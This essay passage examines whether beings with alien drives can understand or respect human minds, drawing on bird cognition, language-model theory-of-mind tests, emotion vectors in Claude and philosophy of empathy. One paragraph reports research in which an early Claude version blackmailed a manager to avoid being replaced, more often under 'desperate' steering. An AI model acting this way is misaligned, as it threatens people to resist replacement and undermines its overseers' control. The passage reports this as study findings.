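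In the final test the window was covered and the room next door was empty, but a loudspeaker there played raven sounds. The ravens hid their food as if another bird were watching only when the peephole was open. They could not have been responding to a rival's gaze, because there was no rival. A rule such as "hurry if you hear a raven and there is an open hole" would explain this, but the birds had little chance to learn it, since no raven had ever spied on them through the hole. Bugnyar and colleagues think the birds generalised from their own spying.

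An earlier experiment also suggests that birds draw on their own experience. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported in 2001 that scrub jays that had stolen food later moved their own if another jay had watched them hide it, while jays that had never stolen did not. However, in 2012 Elske van der Vaart and colleagues reproduced several results on jays with a computer model of a bird that hid more food when it was stressed. If real jays worked this way, they would not be thinking about other birds' minds. James Thom and Clayton tested the idea on scrub jays the following year and concluded that stress did not explain why the birds moved their food.

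All these animals were dealing with drives they had themselves. The ravens, which wanted food, expected a thief that wanted food too. A better test of the stone-arranger's position would involve another animal that wants something different from what the animal being tested wants.

Ljerka Ostojić, Clayton and colleagues came closest to this in 2013 with Eurasian jays, whose males feed their mates during courtship. A male watched his mate eat as much as she wanted of one kind of insect larva, then chose which of two kinds to give her. He tended to give her the other kind, as he would if he knew she had had enough of the first. When he had not seen what she ate, he showed no such preference, so he was not just reacting to her behavior at the time.

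In 2014 the same group fed the male jays first, so that sometimes a male no longer wanted the food his mate still wanted. The males took some account of her appetite, but their own appetite biased their choices. This looks like an egocentric error, since a jay that had just filled up on mealworms found it harder to treat them as a good gift.

Even this evidence is uncertain. In 2021 Piero Amodio, Clayton and colleagues ran five experiments on whether Eurasian jays protect hidden food according to what a watching jay can see or currently wants. They found little sign that the jays do, though some of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had found such effects. They did not repeat the courtship experiment, but it came from the same line of research and also used a small number of birds.

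The female jay's desire also differed from the male's only for an afternoon, and he has tired of foods himself. Some animals do predict creatures whose drives they lack. A plover can lead a fox away from its nest by dragging its wing as if it were broken, though plovers don't share the fox's desire to eat plovers. But evolution could have given plovers this trick without giving them any idea of what foxes want. Researchers could test whether a bird can learn about an unfamiliar drive by letting ravens watch a rival that ignores food and takes only blue bottle caps. If the ravens later hid their bottle caps from this rival but left their meat in the open, they would have understood a desire they did not share.

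### Language models on tests of belief

Language models have passed the false-belief test for several years, though for a long time they failed when someone changed the story. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Michal Kosinski found GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children. The psychologist Tomer Ullman had already tested the earlier GPT-3.5 on altered stories. In the usual version, a woman finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes that it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate.

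Newer models do much better on a wider range of questions. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions of 46 types, many of them adapted from tests for children. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, got over 80% right. Human annotators chose the correct answers, so the scores measure how often models agree with the annotators, not how they compare with an ordinary person taking the test. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage, because it drafted many of the questions and the researchers revised or discarded those on which its answers differed from the annotators'.

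Models did best on questions about emotions and desires, where one might expect a program without feelings to do worst. Most of those scores were between 80% and 95%. On questions about what somebody else can perceive, the median was only about 20%. Guessing among the four options would have produced 25%, so the lower score suggests that the models repeatedly made the same kind of mistake.

The models did poorly on one of the tasks about desires, a written version of an experiment that Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik devised in 1997. In the original, an adult shows delight at broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asks a toddler for some food. Most eighteen-month-olds give her broccoli, while fourteen-month-olds usually give her crackers, which they like better themselves. The models averaged about 60% on the written version, compared with about 95% on another task about people with different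 desires. However, these averages include weak models from 2023, one of which scored below 20%, so they are poor evidence of how the best models perform.

Some of this success could come from patterns in language, without any reasoning about minds. Stories in which somebody leaves the room and an object moves nearly always end with the person looking in the wrong place. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a study of 41 models by Sean Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know. Patterns in language did not fully explain people's sensitivity to it, so people seem to use something that models of this kind don't get from text alone.

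### Acting on what another believes

A model that correctly answers questions about beliefs may not use the answers when it acts. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested this by having models produce beliefs in others instead of reporting them. For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. It can't talk to Liam, but it can move people and objects. It could put both of them in the break room, send Liam out and then move Ava. In the corresponding question task, the model reads a story in which this happens and answers questions about who believes what.

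The results below cover the 440 tasks that involved a false belief. A model passed a question task only if it answered every question about the story correctly.

| | Passed by answering questions | Passed by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | Not tested | Between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |

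All four models were about equally good at answering Slater and colleagues' questions about beliefs, but only GPT-5 could act on beliefs as well as it could answer questions about them. The researchers would have missed this difference if they had only asked questions. GPT-5 was also the only model that beat the human participants, 40 people recruited online who had passed two easy tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because the people moved the characters by dragging them on a screen, whereas the models worked in text.

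Each task also came in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Slater and colleagues found that GPT-5's success varied more between settings than people's. On false-belief tasks, it typically varied by about 4 percentage points for GPT-5 and 2 for people. With only 88 tasks in each setting, chance could produce differences that small, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 depends on the wording more than people do.

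*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between answering questions about what others know and acting on that knowledge. The models controlled agents in a simulated house, where each agent could enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. For example, one agent might have to put a bowl on a table and make sure that another agent, who couldn't see the table, knew it was there. On the harder set of tasks, none of the seven models succeeded in all three attempts at any task, though they answered 45% of the questions about each other's knowledge correctly.

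But the researchers built the harder set around tasks that leading models fail, so a low score was almost guaranteed. On the standard set, the gap sometimes went the other way. Gemini-Pro completed 39% of the tasks but answered only 28% of the questions correctly. A model can apparently coordinate with a partner and still describe the partner's knowledge wrongly, or perhaps some of the tasks don't require it to track that knowledge. Juneja and colleagues did not report human scores.

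*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two players are given different professions and try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose a nurse and a baker see the words "syringe", "flour", "gloves" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, they should both pick "gloves". If only the nurse knows both professions, she should realise that the baker has no reason to think of nursing, and pick "flour". If neither knows the other's profession, "house" is the safest choice.

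Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. In the second, most of the other 13 models did so in only 20–30% of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Most failures were egocentric errors, in which a player picked a word that suited its own profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have made the shared word unusually easy for it to spot.

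The instructions mattered even more in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player's choices. People earned 0.55 points a round as the employee. With ordinary instructions, GPT-4.1 shirked nearly every time and earned 0.37. When the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it earned 0.56. GPT-5 earned 0.53 without being told to do this, which was not significantly different from what people earned.

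In the other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against every opponent. People did worse when the opponent thought further ahead, while GPT-5 did better. But people had at most three seconds to choose, and GPT-5 could reason before it answered.

These results make it hard to argue that language models can only recite the endings of familiar stories. The results are still uneven, though some of the failures may be out of date because companies have released stronger models since most of these tests. The games also involved no feelings, so a player could outguess an employer who is after points without knowing anything about grief.

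### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, for patterns of internal activity that correspond to emotions. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "proud". They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. To find the pattern distinctive of fear, they averaged the activity for stories about fear and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call such a pattern an emotion vector.

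The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user says he has taken Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises from safe to dangerous, even though only the number changes. Other models have similar patterns. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that these patterns are consistent across several languages.

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model by adding vectors to its activity. In one experiment, the model repeatedly chose which of two activities it would prefer. Adding the "blissful" vector while it processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on the scale used for chess ratings, enough to turn an even choice into one the model made about 77% of the time. In another test, an early version of Claude could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. It did so 22% of the time without steering, and 72% of the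 time with more of the "desperate" vector and less of the "calm" one.

The same vectors are active when Claude writes about a frightened character, when a user describes something frightening and when Claude's own situation would frighten a person. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that the model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. The pattern for the current speaker overlaps with the one found in the stories. So Claude uses related patterns to represent other people's emotions and to guide its own behaviour, while keeping some track of whose emotion is whose. This is a little like low-level simulation, in which a person uses her own disgust system to recognise disgust in someone else.

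Steering can also change how a model interprets a face. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in models that process images as well as text, steering with an emotion vector changed which emotion the model identified in 47% of the photographs in one set, but its judgement of the person's gender in only 2%. Vectors taken from text had much the same effect as vectors taken from images. Something a model learned from written descriptions of sadness can therefore affect whether it identifies sadness in a photograph.

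Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it behaves somewhat as a person with an emotion would, and that its representations of emotion concepts cause this behaviour. They do not claim that it feels anything. They also found no emotional state that persists in its activity through a conversation. The representations mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, so when Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotions.

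In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing similar happens in Claude, where an emotion vector affects the output in the same way as any other piece of context. They also point out that the same emotion produces different brain activity in different people and situations, so a fear vector that is always the same seems to them to be a concept of fear rather than an instance of it.

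A language model recalculates at each step which earlier words to draw on, so a fear vector might well change what it attends to, but nobody has tested this. That leaves part of Goldenberg and Gross's objection unsettled. They are right, though, that changing what a model writes isn't enough to show that it has an emotion, because adding a vector for the concept of France would also change what it writes.

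### Strangers who learned from us

Language models are good evidence that a mind, or something like one, can answer questions about human emotions without a human body or upbringing. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) contrasts such models with children, who learn language and mentalising by interacting with other people in a shared world. Questions about emotions were among those the models answered best, but they should have done badly on them if recognising what somebody feels required this kind of childhood.

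Simulation theorists could reply that people did the simulating first. Novelists, biographers and people asking for advice online have imagined or lived through the feelings they describe, and language models learned from what they wrote. This is probably true, but it adds little to the case against the stone-arranger, because the stone-arranger can read too. Books would help it in the same way as its neighbours do when they explain why people visit graves. It would need to read a great deal, though, to match a language model's training text, which includes thousands of widows, at least a few of whom must have put a dead husband's post in a drawer.

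A stronger reply is that the models are not very alien. They learned to predict human writing, and Anthropic's researchers think that the models picked up human patterns of emotion in the process. Angry customers write different letters from satisfied ones, so a model that has to continue both kinds needs some representation of anger. When the same model later plays the part of an assistant, it can use that representation to predict what the assistant would say. If these patterns amount to emotions, the models resemble people in the respect that simulation theorists think is important, so they don't test whether a being with alien drives could understand other minds.

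If Goldenberg and Gross are right, the models are better evidence that something can understand an emotion without feeling it. A program with a detailed concept of fear, and no fear, would understand fear the way the stone-arranger has to understand grief. But unlike the stone-arranger, it would have no strong drive of its own to distract it, and nothing like a heap that it might mistake for what Ruth wants.

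Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives a hint that a model's knowledge of emotions can stay in place while its own emotional profile changes. It reports that Claude's emotion vectors come from its early training on human text, and that later training as an assistant made the vectors for "broody" and "reflective" more active and the one for "enthusiastic" less so. That is a change from one human temperament to another, which is much smaller than a change to a passion for stones. Researchers could test a larger change by training a model to care only about ordered heaps, then checking whether it still understood why a widow would want one particular stone back. But this model would have learned about grief before it cared about heaps, whereas the stone-arranger would have to learn about grief while already wanting the stones.

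## Whether understanding others leads to caring about them

The stone-arranger might learn from books and neighbours what a widow like Ruth is likely to feel, and still feel nothing for her. Or knowing so much about her grief might make that grief unpleasant for it too. Yudkowsky treats predicting people and feeling for them as separate abilities, and the psychopathy studies suggest they are at least partly separate. But if understanding a mind tends to produce concern for it, a being that came to understand people well might not keep its alien emotions for long.

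### Millidge's argument

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that concern for others is a side effect of how mammals learn. By "empathy" he means feeling and responding to others' emotions as if they were one's own, which includes affective empathy and some sympathy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain gets only a few basic signals of what is good or bad for it, such as pain and the taste of food, but it has to deal with countless situations.
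2. It can't try them all, so it learns to estimate how good or bad a new situation will be from the ones it has experienced.
3. It describes situations with general concepts, and it uses the same concepts for itself and others because this is efficient. Separate concepts of "my pain" and "your pain" would take at least twice as much memory and experience.
4. So it represents another's pain much as it represents its own.
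5. Its estimates carry over, and another's pain seems somewhat bad to it as well.

The last step is a mistake, since another animal's injury doesn't hurt the one watching. Millidge thinks this mistake could give even an animal with purely selfish rewards a motive to help.

He doesn't think every good predictor of minds will care about them. His counterexample is AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the value of any outcome and so never has to estimate values from experience. It would model people extremely well, but only to exploit them. The stone-arranger is more like a mammal, because it has to use the heaps it has already built to estimate how much it would like a new one.

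### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that a competent learner would soon stop making this mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, so a child who likes tofu might expect to like feta, but she will find out whether she does when she tastes it. Adults can easily like one and not the other. Eating tofu is also a bit like watching a friend eat it, but only eating it fills one's own stomach. A learner has to tell the two experiences apart to predict what will happen next, and it can then learn to value them differently.

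A small calculation shows both the spillover and the correction. Suppose a toddler estimates how much an event will hurt by adding two numbers, one for a scraped knee and one for the knee being hers. Both start at zero. She scrapes her knee, and it hurts 8 out of 10. She can't tell which feature was responsible, so she raises each number by half of her error, to 4. Only the first number applies when her brother scrapes his knee:

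Her own knee: 4 + 4 = 8

Her brother's knee: 4

The 4 for her brother's scrape is the spillover Millidge describes. His scrape doesn't hurt her, so the 4 is an error, and she lowers the first number by half of it, to 2. The next time she scrapes her own knee, she expects 2 + 4 = 6 but feels 8, so she raises the two numbers to 3 and 5. Her brother's next scrape therefore counts as 3. After ten rounds, it counts as about 0.2.

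The toddler still uses the same concept for their own scraped knee and someone else's. Byrnes accepts that this overlap lasts, so people could keep using their own concepts to understand others after the accidental concern had gone.

Adults still flinch when they see somebody punched in the stomach. Byrnes suggests that flinching takes so little effort that false alarms hardly weaken the habit. Tensing at a movement at the edge of one's vision would be worthwhile even if a blow followed only 2% of the time. But he doubts that such leftover reactions could explain why people submit to torture or upend their lives for others.

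Byrnes thinks lasting concern needs its own mechanism, and he proposes one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), though he says the details of the circuit are speculative. When a woman notices a man, her brain briefly stops attending to her own bodily feelings, so any feeling that comes to mind then is probably about him. Evolutionarily old parts of her brain, such as the hypothalamus, then produce a real reward or punishment. If she sees him as a friend, she finds his pleasure rewarding, and if she sees him as an enemy, she finds his pain rewarding. Learning doesn't remove this concern, because the reward she expects actually arrives. If the toddler really felt 3 out of 10 whenever her brother scraped his knee, her two numbers would settle at 3 and 5.

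Millidge appears to accept much of the criticism. In what seems to be his reply to a commenter, he agrees that strong optimisation would probably remove the spillover, but thinks evolution or an AI's designers could build on it.

### A better learner and a stranger target

The two accounts differ about what should happen as a learner improves and as the other becomes less like it:

| | If concern is spillover | If concern has its own mechanism |
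|---|---|---|
| The learner improves | Better general concepts could widen its concern, but finer distinctions could narrow it | Accidental concern disappears, and concern from the mechanism remains |
| The other is less similar | Concern fades gradually | Concern depends on whether the other triggers the mechanism |

Millidge cites evidence that people empathise less with species more distantly related to them. This fits his account but doesn't rule out Byrnes's, because more distant relatives also tend to have less human faces and voices. Pity for a teddy bear may be better evidence for Byrnes. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes (2025) treats this pity as a false alarm in the mechanism for sympathy. An adult knows that the bear has no feelings, so if her pity were only a mistaken estimate of what it feels, she should have corrected it by now.

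Neither account gives Ruth much reason to expect concern from the stone-arranger. If Millidge is right, its concern should be weak because its goods and harms are so unlike hers. A commenter on his essay also suggests that an AI with drives very different from ours would have more reason to use separate circuits for itself and for people. The same may be true of the stone-arranger, since it would gain little from using one set of concepts for itself and for humans. If Byrnes is right, it would need a social mechanism that responded to humans, and a being that feels no affection may not have one even for its own kind.

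### Catching a feeling

Emotional contagion is the simplest way for one being to share another's distress. Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* describes shared emotion as a biological response that evolved with parental care and group living. A parent who is upset by a baby's crying has a reason to attend to the baby, and an animal that becomes afraid when its neighbour does can run before it sees the predator.

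Millidge mentions experiments in which rats became more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat get electric shocks, and others in which rats wouldn't pull a lever for food if it shocked another rat. The second result looks like concern, but the rats may just have disliked the squealing. Similarly, Byrnes suggests that rats that free trapped companions, which they do only when they feel friendly towards them, might simply find a happy squeak rewarding.

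Catching a feeling doesn't determine how an animal responds to it. Someone who catches Ruth's sorrow can feel better by comforting her or by leaving, as the young man at the next grave did. Byrnes notes that sympathy itself gives people a motive to look away, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. To help Ruth, a person also has to know that the sorrow is hers. So distinguishing self from other, which on Byrnes's account removes accidental concern, also lets people direct their concern toward the right person.

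Telling people apart can also limit concern. Millidge describes a brain study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian adolescents who at first responded to suffering on both sides, but later responded less to the other side's suffering and more to their own side's.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated knowing about a need from being affected by it. In their simplest simulation, only one of two agents can reach food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and stays low until it eats. The researchers trained four versions of the agent with the food:

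| What the agent knew and wanted | What it did |
|---|---|
| It wanted only to keep its own energy up | Rarely passed food |
| It also saw its partner's energy | Rarely passed food |
| It could not see its partner's energy, but its partner's need counted half as much as its own | Passed food often, including when its partner didn't need it |
| It saw its partner's energy, and its partner's need counted half as much as its own | Passed food mainly when its partner needed it |

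Knowledge made the agents' help more accurate but didn't motivate them to help. This result follows almost directly from the design, because Yoshida and Man built concern for the partner into the last two versions, and passing food never raised the giver's own energy. The agents also received their partner's energy as a separate input from their own, which made spillover unlikely.

### Frog and Toad

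In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for shared representations of self and other in small artificial neural networks. Wyrick designed a simple game in which Frog and Toad travel along a strip of ground. Rough ground drains their energy, and a player who runs out gets stuck. The scene scrolls only if both keep moving, so a stuck player soon holds up the other. Frog can hop forward, jump for a fly to regain energy, leap over rough ground or give Toad some energy. Wyrick generated about six million positions, labelled each with roughly the best move for Frog, and trained networks of 50 different designs to choose it.

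To find neurons that behaved like mirror neurons, Wyrick measured how much each artificial neuron's activity rose when only Frog was in distress and when only Toad was. Each neuron's score was the smaller of the two increases, so it had to respond to both players' distress to score well. In one network, which chose the labelled move 92% of the time, four of the 17 neurons in the first layer stood out. One neuron's activity rose from 0.003 to about 0.04 when Toad was in distress and slightly higher when Frog was, which gave it a score of about 0.037.

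Wyrick found that this shared activity peaked early in training, once a network could play fairly well, and then declined as the network made fewer errors. Byrnes would expect something like this as a learner got better at telling the two players apart.

The shared signal also contributed less to helping Toad than one might hope, and Frog's help depended largely on telling the two players apart. In the network with the four neurons, the shared signal acted mainly through a pathway that led Frog to leap over rough ground, which protects Frog. One pathway to helping Toad used only neurons that distinguished the players, while another combined these with the shared neurons. When only Toad was in distress, both helping pathways were more active than the leaping one, and the network usually chose to help when that was the labelled move.

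But the experiment provides little evidence about concern. The game used the same number, 9, to mark either player's distress, so a neuron that merely detected a 9 could look like a mirror neuron. The networks learned to copy labelled moves, not to seek rewards, so nothing was good or bad for them, and they had no values to extend to another player. Helping Toad was also often in Frog's interest, and the two players had the same needs. A test closer to the stone-arranger's case would make Toad need something that was useless to Frog.

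Researchers have also tried to create overlap deliberately. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes an attempt to make language models less deceptive by training them to process paired prompts more similarly, where one prompt is about the model and the other is about somebody else. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on correctly identifying which internal activity represents the self and which the other.

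### Caring about the wrong thing

Even if spillover lasted in the stone-arranger, the wrong events might trigger it. A collapsed heap is the worst thing that happens to the stone-arranger, so it might pity a builder when a lorry tips gravel onto his drive, though he ordered it and is pleased. It might feel nothing when Ruth puts her husband's letter in a drawer, because that doesn't resemble a collapse.

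If somebody scattered the stones on the grave, the stone-arranger might pity Ruth when she was upset, but for the wrong reason. It could collect the stones, stack them beautifully and expect her to be grateful. Byrnes describes a human version of this mistake, in which someone wants other people to have what she would like herself, especially if she pays them little attention.

The stone-arranger might also be upset about the stones rather than about Ruth. If disorder in anyone's stones bothered it, learning would not remove its reaction, since the scattered row really would be unpleasant for it. But it would be just as upset if Ruth had scattered the stones herself because she wanted them that way.

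Another commenter on Millidge's essay points out that understanding what someone values may lead to valuing the object instead of the person. Someone who understands how much a friend likes chocolate may come to want chocolate himself, rather than want his friend to have it. If there isn't enough for both, they will compete. Similarly, the better the stone-arranger understood how precious one beach stone was to Ruth, the more it might want that stone.

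Yoshida and Man's work suggests another way for concern to go wrong. In some experiments, an agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned how its own expressions related to its own energy, then interpreted its partner's in the same way. This was reasonable because both agents produced expressions by the same rule. But if the stone-arranger goes quiet when it is content, it might mistake Ruth's silence at the grave for contentment.

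Spillover would work better at a more abstract level. The stone-arranger and Ruth both want things and sometimes don't get them. If the stone-arranger used the same concept for its own disappointments and hers, and knew what she wanted, its concern could extend to the letter in the drawer. But it would have to understand her fairly well first, and it would still have plenty of chances to learn that her disappointments do it no harm.

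### Knowing someone well enough to hurt them

People can use their understanding of others to be cruel as well as kind. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who is very good at imagining another person's point of view and uses this skill to capture, imprison and torture him. Spite may even require some understanding. Suppose a thief burns her fingers on a kettle she stole, and the owner is glad because he believes it hurt her. He would be disappointed if he thought she enjoyed it.

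Concern also makes people easier to manipulate. If Ruth's cousin can't bear to see her unhappy, Ruth can get her way by looking unhappy. A swindler who feels nothing for her might see through the act and not give in.

Helpful behaviour doesn't prove concern either. Byrnes distinguishes people who are kind because it benefits them from those who find another's happiness rewarding in itself. Only the first group has reason to stop when kindness no longer benefits them. The stone-arranger might bring Ruth soup every Sunday because she lets it search her garden for flat stones, and stop coming once it has found them all.

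Suppose it knows that Ruth is loneliest after lunch on Sundays. It could visit then to keep her company, or it could ask for the beach stones then because she would agree to almost anything to make a visitor stay. Both actions rely on the same prediction, so the townspeople can't tell which it will choose from how well it understands her. They would also need to know what it wants from the visit.

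## Whether respect needs fellow feeling

A being that never came to care about Ruth might still respect her, as the groundskeeper does when he clips the grass around her stones by hand. But he is human, and perhaps he would never have learned to respect anyone without first feeling for somebody, which the stone-arranger has never done.

Bringing Ruth soup only in exchange for searching her garden needn't be disrespectful. Immanuel Kant, whose work lies behind most modern accounts of respect for persons, accepted that people use one another all the time, for example when they buy bread. He objected to treating a person merely as a means, as if she had no value beyond her usefulness. If the garden ran out of flat stones and the stone-arranger then saw no reason to leave the ones on the grave alone, that would be disrespectful.

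### Bargains, rules and claims

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished two attitudes that people call respect. Appraisal respect is thinking well of someone's character or conduct, so people can earn or lose it. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact about a person or thing its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to let that fact limit one's conduct. A juror who thinks the defendant is a scoundrel has no appraisal respect for him, but she shows him recognition respect if she listens to his evidence because he has a right to a hearing.

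Recognition respect is broad enough to include a sailor who takes proper account of the sea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) describes a finer classification by Stephen Hudson. In it, a tennis player has obstacle respect for her opponent's backhand because it could stop her winning, and a driver has directive respect for the speed limit if he intentionally keeps to it.

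Obstacle respect can look very good from the outside. Suppose one of Ruth's stones is worth 10 to the stone-arranger, trouble with the police would cost it 60, and it has a 20% chance of being caught. When Ruth goes to stay with her sister, the chance falls to 5%:

Ruth at home: expected cost 0.20 × 60 = 12, so it leaves the stone

Ruth away: expected cost 0.05 × 60 = 3, so it takes the stone

Ruth's wishes affect the stone-arranger's calculation only through the police. Raising the penalty to 600 would make the expected penalty 30 even while she was away. Her stones would then be safe, but the stone-arranger would not respect her any more than before.

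A stone-arranger with directive respect for the churchyard's rules would leave the stones alone whether or not Ruth was at home. But if the parish abolished the rule against removing stones, the arranger would take them immediately. And if Ruth offered it a stone while the rule was in force, it would refuse.

Darwall's later work explains what both versions leave out. In one of his examples, a man is standing on your foot. He might move because he would like there to be less pain in the world, or because it is your foot and you have the authority to tell him to get off it. Only the second reason treats you as someone who can make a claim on him. Darwall calls such reasons "authority- rather than outcome-regarding" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Second-Person Standpoint*). Similarly, a stone-arranger that respected Ruth would leave her stones where they were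 because she has the authority to decide, even if it was sure they would look better in a heap.

### Treaties with unsympathetic aliens

The aliens in *Sympathetic Minds* might keep a treaty because they had calculated how much reprisals would hurt them, which is obstacle respect. They might also cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Yudkowsky thinks they could cooperate with a partner able to predict their decision, because planning to cheat would lead the partner to cheat too. This calculation is cleverer, but the aliens are still seeking their own advantage.

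Readers of the essay disagreed about how much to trust such a being. One thought a paperclip maximiser too weak to overpower people would be about as good a trading partner as a human, though a bit creepy. Another replied that it would betray its partners as soon as it could.

A third commenter suggested that unsympathetic aliens might have a system of honour and obligation, because they would need something to hold their society together. Yudkowsky agreed that they "might well develop an instinct to keep their promises", but he did not think they would develop any honour that depends on imagining oneself in another's place. An instinct to keep promises would go beyond obstacle respect, since it could work even when nobody could retaliate.

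Whether the aliens' promise-keeping amounted to recognition respect would depend partly on what they did when somebody released them from a promise. Suppose they have promised to deliver ore on Friday, but the buyers' warehouse floods on Thursday and the buyers ask them not to come. Aliens with only an instinct to keep their word might deliver the ore to the flooded warehouse anyway. Aliens that regarded the promise as something they owed to the buyers would keep the ore, because the buyers had given up their claim to it. Responding in this second way requires some mentalising but no shared feeling.

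### Kennett's argument

So far this shows only that respect without fellow feeling is conceivable. Kennett (2002), in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, argued that some people already come close to it. Kennett thought a comparison of psychopathy and autism favoured Kant's followers, who base morality on principles that one could rationally will everybody to follow, over Hume's, who base it on shared feeling. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

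1. People with psychopathy lack empathy, and they are amoral.
2. Autistic people also lack empathy, but many of them are deeply concerned to do the right thing.
3. So a lack of empathy can't be what makes people with psychopathy amoral.
4. Autistic people care about finding out what they have reason to do and then doing it, and people with psychopathy don't.
5. So moral agency depends on this concern for reasons, not on empathy.

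Kennett calls the concern "reverence for reason". She uses "empathy" to mean imagining oneself in another's place and catching the other's emotion as a result. She accepts that empathy helps people learn what others' interests are, but she thinks someone can treat those interests as reasons without it.

Two of Kennett's examples come from autistic people's own accounts. Temple Grandin described building a mental library of "videotapes" of how people behaved, which she replayed to predict what others would do. Jim Sinclair described meeting someone who was sobbing with grief and unable to answer questions about what would help. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that doing something would be better than doing nothing, but took some time to realise that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees this as a concern to do the right thing, whatever it turned out to be.

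If she is right, the stone-arranger has a good chance of learning to respect other minds without grieving. It could build up a library of remembered funerals, much as Grandin built up her mental videotapes, but it would also need to care about what it had reason to do.

### Whether autistic people lack empathy

Most of Kennett's critics attack the claim that autistic people lack empathy. In *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, Bollard (2013) argues that they have trouble working out what others feel but largely share the feelings they notice. Sinclair calls the difficulty "not understanding rather than not caring". Bollard describes a study in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did reacted emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children. In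 another study, autistic adults were worse than others at judging what people in photographs were feeling, but when the researchers told them, they reacted emotionally about as strongly as anyone else.

Elisa Aaltola also argued in 2014 that affective empathy is central to moral agency. If she and Bollard are right, autistic people are not an example of morality without shared feeling. Hume's followers can then easily explain the contrast with psychopathy, because autistic people share others' distress and people with psychopathy share it much less.

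Bollard also doubts that Sinclair acted from reverence for reason. Sinclair might have wanted to do what was right, to do what people normally do when somebody cries, or simply to comfort the person. Any of these motives would have led to the same touch. Bollard adds that Sinclair was emotionally affected by the person's distress. That may be true, but the passage she quotes mentions only noticing the distress and trying to work out what to do.

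Bollard's reply removes Kennett's best evidence without showing that Kennett's conclusion is false. Bollard agrees that reverence for reason is necessary for moral agency. She thinks affective empathy supports it by drawing people's attention to situations that call for a moral decision. Kant similarly wrote that people should not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings, because those feelings can move them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. Bollard also quotes the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, who points out that correct principles won't make someone a good helper if they can't see that another person is in pain.

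But Bollard stresses that a Kantian can value affective empathy only as a means, and a means can have substitutes. A neighbour might remember the anniversary of the funeral because he feels a pang when he passes the grave, while the stone-arranger could write the date in a diary. The diary would not help with a grief that nobody had told the stone-arranger about, so it would not always be a good substitute.

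### What feeling and rules contribute

In *Kant, emotion and autism*, Dineen (2018) defends a Kantian view while accepting, for the sake of argument, that autistic people share others' feelings. She cites a study of autistic adolescents who believed that they felt compassion but had difficulty using it to decide what to do in challenging social situations. They also reported more personal distress than other adolescents. Dineen concludes that these adolescents must rely on something other than feeling to make moral decisions, probably rules that they try to apply without exceptions.

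This shows that feeling is not enough to tell people what to do, though it might still be why they want to know. Similarly, a lost driver needs a map to find the hospital but has a separate reason for going there.

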